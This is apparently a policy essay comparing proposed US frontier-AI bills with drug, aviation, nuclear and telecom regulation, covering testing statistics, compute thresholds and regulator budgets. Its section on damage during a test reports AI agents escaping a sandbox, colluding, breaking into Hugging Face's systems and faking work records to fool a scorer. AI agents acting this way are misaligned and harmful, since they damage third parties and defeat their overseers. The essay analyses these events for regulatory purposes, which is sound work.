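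The test reports that President Biden's 2023 order required were the start of a better process, but Trump cancelled the order in the first week of his second term. Seventeen days before the letter to Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise in an emergency and overreach.

The government has since asked for more. Companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to work with external auditors. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire safety auditors. They added that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

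Sacks was largely right that voluntary review would become less voluntary, but stopping the order in May, as he tried to do, would not have prevented this. The Commerce Department used export controls that existed long before the order, and OpenAI changed a model because officials asked. Developers now face some of the burdens of an approval system, such as delay and the risk of refusal, without the written criteria or the appeal that a drug company gets.

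### September

Trump's 14 September post about a strong and smart president extended his objection from one order to AI regulation in general. One argument for an agency is that its decisions depend less on who holds office and whom he last spoke to, a problem the cancelled ceremony in May illustrates well.

By then, senators' own proposals included a kill switch bill from Kennedy, a safety bill from Hawley and a plan from Bernie Sanders, none with a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Sanders's bill, published on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Its ban, like the one ControlAI proposes, goes further than anything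 in reactor licensing.

The Senate was also working on a general framework under its majority leader, John Thune. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent him a letter with its minimum demands (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. These demands are a fair standard for judging the bills that followed.

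### Three bills with one address

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations, let the government block a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Like the FDA and the FAA, a regulator inside Commerce would be part of a department whose secretary answers to the president. The NRC and the FCC are instead commissions with several members. Commerce has the further drawback that it exists partly to promote American business, which conflicts with regulating it. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because it decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it.

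### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of this bill in July. Trahan has since revised it, so the July text shows the bill's general design, but the numbers may have changed.

In July the compute threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the one Anthropic had proposed in June. Every developer above it would have had to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and to report serious incidents. Large developers would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a developer as "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

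The additional revenue requirement left a gap. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model, used it only for its own research and had $20 million in revenue would not have counted as large, so it would have needed neither the framework nor the audit. Yet a model can escape or attack someone's computers without earning anything. Anthropic's framework would have covered this laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because either revenue or spending was enough.

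The largest companies would have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the regulator licensed. Its examiners could have seen the company's unredacted records at any time. They would have judged whether the company's precautions ensured that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". The FDA asks a similar question about a drug, but its reviewers consider the drug's use for one disease and have trial data on both benefits and risks.

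Suppose a verifier expects a model to save 200 lives through better medical diagnoses, but sees some chance that it will help cause an epidemic that kills a million people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and the model passes. If it is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is 500 lives and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so the result would depend mostly on who made the estimate, and the bill gave that task to a private firm that the developer chose and paid.

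*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release after a verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier had 72 hours to report a risk once it found one. The bill defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order lasted up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

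The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October used the same casualty and damage figures and the same 45-day period, but it required the department to persuade a judge before acting. Trahan and Obernolte's version let the Secretary act first. The developer could then challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary had to justify it, and afterwards in court. The FAA follows the same sequence when it grounds aircraft. Disobeying the order carried a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or up to $450 million for one violation lasting 45 days, and deliberate disobedience was a crime.

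The July version also made this procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic, although officials could have argued that an export control served another purpose.

Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. Without such standards, the verifiers would resemble the engineers to whom the FAA delegates its work, except that they would have no certification basis to check a design against. The bill therefore falls short of the coalition's first demand, but it meets the demand about states, which the July version did not. Backers quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Obernolte's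 office, had praised the earlier version for setting uniform national rules. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Trahan's office explained the July bill section by section without citing any existing agency as a precedent.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, but in the older agencies' terms it is product approval, because the permission applies to a model and not to the company that makes it. This is the closest of the three bills to what Hassett described in May.

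It also divides the work much as the FDA does. Independent verification organisations would test the model and the government would decide, while for drugs, companies pay for clinical trials and the FDA rules on the results. But the FDA's staff also analyse the trial data themselves. A Commerce official who could only read a verifier's conclusion would have little basis for deciding whether to veto a model.

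Approval before release comes late for some of the dangers that worry Schiff. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote of researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". A rule about release would not by itself have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests. Schiff also called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. His own comparison was with social media, which he thinks Congress was wrong to let regulate itself.

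If Hashim and colleagues are right that the administration already decides in effect what developers may release, the MONITOR Act would mainly change how the government makes that decision. When a federal agency turns a company down under a statute, the company can normally ask a court whether the agency followed the law and had adequate reasons, but it has no decision to appeal after a telephone call from the White House.

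### The SAFE AI Act

The third bill is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

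The NRC's resident inspectors are the closest precedent for basing government evaluators permanently inside the company, but the inspectors mostly observe the plant's staff, whereas the evaluators would do the testing themselves. The FAA offers a partial precedent for that, since its own pilots fly some of the tests before it certifies an aircraft. The SAFE AI Act's duty begins before internal use, so it would cover a case like Hugging Face better than the MONITOR Act's rule on release, provided that the evaluators reached the model before it could do harm during the company's own tests.

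Government-set standards would serve the same purpose as the FAA's certification basis, and they fully meet the coalition's first demand. They also make the bill depend on someone knowing what the standards should require.

Two other provisions go beyond what the four agencies do. One would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. Lawsuits already serve as a second safeguard alongside the FDA's review of drugs, and the bill would create both review and liability for AI at once.

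The other would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. CAISI might, for example, cap the computing power a company devotes to research by AI systems. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The NRC does something slightly similar when it holds a new reactor at 5 per cent of full power during early tests, but it knows in advance what full power will be. The FDA has never told drug companies as a group to discover medicines more slowly.

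When the sponsors announced their outline on 19 November, they did not present any of it as copied from an existing agency. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy said that companies ought to show they had "done their homework" before wide use. Drug approval rests on the same principle, but she did not mention drugs. The sponsors may have avoided the comparison for political reasons. After Hassett named the FDA, opponents spent the rest of May attacking the idea of an FDA for AI, although the draft order did not contain one.

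The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. That is quick for an agency writing rules on a new subject, since Congress gave the NRC almost nine years to write rules for new kinds of reactor, but it is longer than a frontier model usually stays current. Until then, the Secretary would be halting models without published standards, as Commerce did in June, though this time under a law Congress had written for the purpose.

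Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto what they pass. If he signed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a few weeks before his successor took office.

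## Whether a general-purpose model can be tested like a drug, an aircraft or a reactor

All three bills depend on someone testing a model and deciding whether the results are good enough. The law must first specify what to test, because a developer turns one large training run into several quite different things.

### What the tester would be testing

A developer begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The fine-tuned model answers questions and refuses some requests. Customers usually get it inside a larger system that includes written instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser.

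Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can break into a bank's computers. The base model may fail because it follows instructions poorly, and the fine-tuned version may refuse. A customer may remove the refusals with a little more training, and the model may then succeed if it has a tool for running code and ten hours to work. Each of these results would be accurate, so the regulator would have to decide which one the approval depends on.

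OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the filters that protect its public products, because it wants to know the most a model can do. This is sensible, since filters can fail and someone who stole the model wouldn't install them. But these tests don't measure how well the filters work, so a regulator would also need results from tests with the filters on.

A developer's models can also be more dangerous together than apart, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass a test that the two would fail together. Many models also give better answers when they spend more computing time on a question, so the same model might pass at a dollar a question and fail at a thousand dollars.

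An approval could specify the version, the tools and the computing time, much as a type certificate limits an airliner's speed and altitude. But such an approval would be very narrow, and many routine updates would fall outside it. Carpenter and Ezell worried about this lack of an "identifiable thing to approve."

### Counting the computation

A compute threshold might let a regulator avoid these questions by counting only the operations that went into training, but it could miss models that advance the frontier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations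 than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the total includes reinforcement learning. Someone replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

A law with this threshold might therefore cover the strongest Claude models and miss several that were at or near the frontier when they were released. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably cover more of them, but it would also cover models such as Llama 3.1 that newer ones have long since surpassed.

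In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that also used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

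They also doubt that anyone can count the operations consistently. A developer might spend 6 × 10^25 operations on a final training run, 3 × 10^25 on having another model write practice material for it, and 2 × 10^25 on an attempt that crashed. If the law counts only the final run, the developer is well below the threshold, but if it counts everything, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Either rule is defensible, but two states could easily choose differently, and a developer near the threshold would have reason to arrange its work so that less of it counts.

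Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another measure in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. A better algorithm lowers the loss even when computation stays the same, so this would fix the main fault of a compute threshold. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and welcoming shared measures, but objected that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A developer could stay within the limit while putting more effort into that later stage of training.

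A threshold based on dangerous capabilities, which Altman preferred in 2023, is closer to what people care about than one based on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would also give developers an incentive not to test, because a company can't report a capability it never looked for. Mandatory testing by outsiders would remove much of that incentive. Compute can still serve as a rough first filter for which developers must report to a regulator, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the compute threshold is safe.

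### How many clean results are enough

Once the regulator has chosen what to test, it needs to know how much testing would be convincing. If a product causes harm with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without harm, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n.

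If 3,000 patients took a drug and none developed liver failure, that would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 of them could still suffer liver failure, which is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval. Showing that an airliner fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours, so engineers rely on fault trees instead.

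If only the number of trials matters, a general-purpose model is far easier to test than an aircraft. An AI service that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in 10 million will fail 100 times a day. Ruling out a higher failure rate would take 30 million requests without a failure, which a service of that size handles in about 43 minutes.

Judging the answers is slower. If a person spent one minute on each, 30 million answers would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. A developer would probably use another model to judge them. If the judge missed one bad answer in ten at random, the developer could compensate by running about 33 million tests. But more tests would not reveal a kind of bad answer that the judge always missed.

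A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million requests. If the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the result is a new model and, strictly speaking, the developer must start testing again from zero.

### When the tests don't resemble use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion daily requests come from people seriously trying to make a weapon. A random sample of 30 million requests would include only about 30 of theirs. If the model helped with one in ten of these requests, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that the sample showed no failures. The model would fail 100 times a day, the same rate as before, but every failure would help someone trying to make a weapon.

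Testers can write dangerous requests themselves instead of waiting for them to turn up. If a model refuses 3,000 of them, the same rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate for requests like those. But if a model failed at exactly that rate, someone who tried 3,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The testers' requests must also be varied, because 3,000 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

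Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. They often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug later. But some users of an AI model, unlike patients, search for the conditions under which it will do the most harm.

### A trial with 153 novices

The closest equivalent to a clinical trial of AI's dangers took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to learn techniques used in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the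 other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

The trial's design had much of what the FDA expects. The researchers registered the main outcome before they started, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, paid for part of the trial but had no authority over its design. The forum also describes such comparisons, in which novices attempt a task with and without a model, as a way for developers to assess the risk of biological weapons.

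Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is only weak evidence that the models of 2025 were no help to a beginner. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The AI group also learned to grow cells about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74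 to 2.62.

The trial also found limits in the models that a written benchmark would probably have missed. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would find hard to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A regulator could learn much from this trial about how to run the next one, which would have to be larger. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 640 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The regulator would also have to decide how much help is too much. No American agency has decided whether a model that makes success 1.4 times as likely should stay off the market, or where to set the limit between 1.4 and 2.62 times.

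The products also changed during the trial. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model in August 2025, and the participants got both. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old, and they warned against using the results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. An eight-week trial is short by medical standards, but it would take up about a sixth of the life of a model that lasts a year, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and analyse the results.

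### Running out of tests

Developers and outside evaluators mostly use faster tests, in which the model works alone on a computer. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and calculates each model's time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

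One reason is that models keep passing nearly every test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) noted that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model passes nearly every test, the evaluator learns only that its ability is above the level of the hardest one. Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive because people have to do them too. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours would take 8,100 hours of skilled work, about four years for one person.

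Tests of many important abilities also have no answer key. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator short of testers therefore can't yet rely on models to invent tests. It could measure hacking more easily than deception, because it can check whether an attack on a computer worked.

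A time horizon also describes ability at a success rate of only 50 per cent. An employer would find that rate poor, but an attacker can try again, and with two independent attempts the chance of at least one success rises to 75 per cent.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. This trend may not continue, and the figure mostly concerns software. But officials who spent those 18 months writing standards around today's tests could easily end up with tests that every new model passed.

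### Damage during a test

In July 2026 a safety test caused harm. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without access to the open internet. Some got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied some of its private code.

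Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

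OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier round of the same test, and the staff on call decided not to stop that round. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software service offline, but resumed testing two days later, and agents found another way out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

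The model that caused most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release review might never have covered it. Drug trials also expose people to danger before approval, but those volunteers consent to the risk, and Hugging Face had not.

Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed the danger too. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. A thousand separate tests would find no escape about 90 per cent of the time. If 20,000 agents run together, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one gets out, and it can then tell the others how. METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have achieved alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

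The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. In a drug trial, the records are false only if a person makes a mistake or cheats. METR also had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

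OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, a test of the finished product might correctly have given a good result. The danger came from how the company ran its laboratory. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

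### AI in medicine and aviation

The FDA and the FAA already have to deal with AI in the products they regulate. Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised do one job, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan. The manufacturer can compare the software's answers with those of specialists on a fixed set of scans. A 2022 law also lets it get some later changes approved in advance if it specifies what will change and how it will test the result. Advance approval is a useful idea for frontier models, though their developers often can't predict what a new round of training will change.

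A device that uses generative AI to converse with patients is harder to assess, because nobody can list everything it might be asked or every acceptable answer. In August 2026 the FDA published a paper on assessing such devices somewhat as clinicians are assessed. Examiners give new doctors written tests and watch them handle a sample of cases. Senior colleagues supervise their early years, and their speciality limits the work they do. For a device, this might mean a broad test, a defined set of conditions it may advise on, and close human supervision until it has a good record.

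This seems a reasonable way to handle a medical chatbot, but examiners know much more about people than about models. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease will almost certainly recognise a common one, whereas a model can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. A fault in a model also affects every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Finally, the approach relies on medicine's agreed idea of good practice, which has no equivalent for a general-purpose model that may be writing a poem for one user and controlling a computer for another.

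The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI in aircraft separates systems that are fixed after training ("learned AI") from those that continue to learn in service. A manufacturer can test a fixed system, show that every aircraft carries the same version, and treat an update as a change to the design. A system that keeps learning may behave differently next month from the version the FAA examined, so a single approval before service isn't enough.

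By this definition, most frontier models are fixed between updates, since their weights do not change while people use them. They are still harder to certify than this suggests, because their behavior can change while their weights stay the same. The agents in the ExploitGym test had fixed weights but behaved very differently after reading one another's messages. A model can pick up new methods from a web page, a file of notes or another model without further training. An aircraft manufacturer can control what information reaches the aircraft's software, but a general-purpose model is useful largely because its users can give it anything.

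### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by regulating the company instead of the model. They argue that it makes sense to approve each drug because a pill does not usually become more dangerous through anything its manufacturer does after shipping it. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so supervisors watch the whole bank. They think a frontier AI developer is more like the bank, because an attack on its systems or a badly supervised internal model could affect everything it makes.

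In their example, a law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Officials can check a company's accounts much more easily than they can decide whether a failed training run counts towards a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a spending threshold would need updating less often than a compute threshold. A developer might try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier companies that this would be easy to spot.

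A covered company would not have to work out when an updated model becomes a new one. It could report regularly on the tests it had run and any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether it called them a new release, an update or an experiment. The rules could cover things that no model test would reveal, such as how the company guards its research secrets and whether it checks employees who could sabotage its systems.

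The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this approach. OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year, so a law of this kind would have covered it whatever it intended to do with the prototype. A regulator could have required the company to isolate its tests properly and to stop them after a serious alert. Neither rule would have depended on a definition of the model or an estimate of how often it fails.

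But Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address whom to regulate. They describe a range of possible requirements for companies, from publishing information to inspections as intensive as a nuclear plant's, and deliberately don't choose among them. They acknowledge that detecting new abilities and measuring the risks would remain difficult. An inspector who knew everything about how a company works would still need a way to decide whether its next model is too dangerous to train or release, and would face the same arithmetic and the same shortage of good tests.

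The spending trigger also misses dangerous models from smaller companies. Suppose the cost of building a model with a particular ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $110 million in 2028, and the law would not cover a company with that budget. If the model can help with biological weapons, it is still dangerous after the leading companies have moved on to something more powerful. This worry is more than theoretical, since Kaplan's figures show how much developers can now do with relatively little computation.

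Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and say they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. A government could begin that work before anyone agreed on how to test a model.

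## Staff, money, independence and the number of firms

A law that requires tests also requires people to run them, check the company's records and decide what the results mean. The FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC together employ tens of thousands of people and fund them in very different ways. CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI models, is far smaller than any of these agencies.

### Five budgets

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives the agency's staff, budget and fees for 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) gives the FDA's funding for the same year. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives CAISI's budget. The other figures are rounded, and the staff numbers for the FDA and CAISI are estimates.

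| Agency | Employees | Annual budget | Share from industry fees | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | about 16,000 | $7.07 billion | 52% | more than 20,000 approved prescription drug products, plus devices, food and tobacco |
| FAA | about 45,000, including about 7,500 in safety | more than $20 billion, including about $1.8 billion for safety | close to zero | thousands of airlines, manufacturers and repair stations |
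| NRC | 2,802 | $971 million | 84% | 95 power reactors and 29 research reactors and similar sites, plus users of nuclear materials |
| FCC | about 1,400 | about $390 million | 100% | about 3 million spectrum licences |
| CAISI | about 30 | $11 million | none | no licences; voluntary agreements with five developers |

The FDA had nearly 20,000 employees before the government cut about 3,500 of its jobs in 2025. The estimate for CAISI uses a figure from the Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, which reckons that a technical employee there costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that price, $11 million pays for 31 people and leaves nothing for computing. (IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, because it counts a loan from a government technology fund.)

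These totals aren't directly comparable. Most of the FAA's employees run air traffic control. Taxes on tickets and fuel fund much of the agency's work, so passengers contribute a lot, while Boeing pays very little for certification. Fees cover 52 per cent of the FDA's spending overall, but 73 per cent of its spending on human drugs and about 1 per cent of its spending on food.

The staff numbers also leave out people who work for the regulator but aren't on its payroll, such as Boeing's own certification engineers. And they don't measure how good the staff are or whether their managers will back them when they refuse something.

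Even so, the NRC's budget is 88 times CAISI's. The NRC has about five reactor oversight staff per power reactor, and most reactors change little from year to year. CAISI has about six people for each developer it has an agreement with, and each of those developers may release several models a year.

### Where the agencies find their experts

In the 1980s the FDA reviewed drugs slowly, partly because it had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target review times, now ten months for most new drugs and six for urgent ones. A company pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency has negotiated the terms with the industry, and the current version expires in September 2027.

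The fees pay for reviewers, but the deadlines may affect the reviews. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had safety problems more often than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the data, and the pattern doesn't prove that haste was the cause. An AI regulator with 30 days to review each model would have more reason to worry about haste.

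The FDA also gets expertise from advisory committees of outside doctors, statisticians and patients' representatives, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then hold a non-binding vote. In November 2020 a committee voted almost unanimously that the main trial evidence did not show that Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned. The vote did not change the decision, but it made it publicly known that the agency had overruled its advisers. An AI agency could copy this system cheaply, except where the evidence is classified.

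The FAA relies on company engineers to make findings on its behalf, and the 737 MAX exposed the limits of this arrangement. It also relies on private committees to write technical standards. RTCA, a non-profit whose committees include manufacturers, airlines and officials, produced the software standard DO-178C.

The NRC bills companies by the hour for reviewing their applications and charges each reactor an annual fee of more than $5 million. The law requires owners to pay, so an owner who dislikes an inspector's findings can't withhold the money, as a member of a voluntary industry body could. Some of the NRC's budget goes to the national laboratories. Sandia, for example, wrote MELCOR, which simulates a melting reactor core, and NRC staff can use it to check a company's calculations without relying on the company's software. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of government tests that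 developers have never seen.

Money has not solved the NRC's staffing problem. In the 2025 fiscal year, 335 employees left and 105 joined, and resignations rose from 30 to 127. The agency recruits well at entry level but struggles to keep people after years of training, when they are most valuable to private employers. It has concluded that it cannot "match the private sector dollar-for-dollar". It has nevertheless asked Congress for 7 per cent fewer positions in 2027, partly because it expects reviews to become more efficient.

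The FCC has a small engineering office with a laboratory in Maryland, and leaves much of the technical detail to industry. Its limits on stray signals depend on measurement methods from a private standards committee. The engineering association IEEE wrote the Wi-Fi standard, and the FCC mainly decides which frequencies a router may use and how strongly it may transmit. This works well because a router that ignored the common standard couldn't connect to anyone's phone. AI developers have no such commercial reason to agree on how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

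### CAISI's forty evaluations

According to Görgen, CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations of models before release. Some of its work has been very good. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

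But a total of 40 evaluations is weak evidence of what CAISI could do as a regulator, because an evaluation might be a few days of testing on one danger or a month's work on several, and a developer could ignore the result. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the details from its website within days. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to White House officials to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. By November CAISI had stopped publishing them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

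CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, took over as acting director (Jamie Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By the autumn CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

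Pay is the usual explanation for the government's shortage of AI experts. IFP expects that CAISI will have to pay most technical staff at or above the top of the main federal scale, about $195,000, and senior researchers more. Special hiring rules allow this. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the highest federal pay at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what even a typical AI specialist earns in industry.

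CAISI gets round this partly by using outside experts and tests. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to come as guest researchers or through non-profit groups, as well as through ordinary hiring. In October Scale AI, a data company, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Partnerships like this give a small office access to skills it couldn't afford. But Scale sells data and testing to AI developers, and one of them, Meta, owns almost half of Scale.

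CAISI may get more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The 2027 budget request would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a minimal version that ran basic evaluations, and that CAISI would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan.

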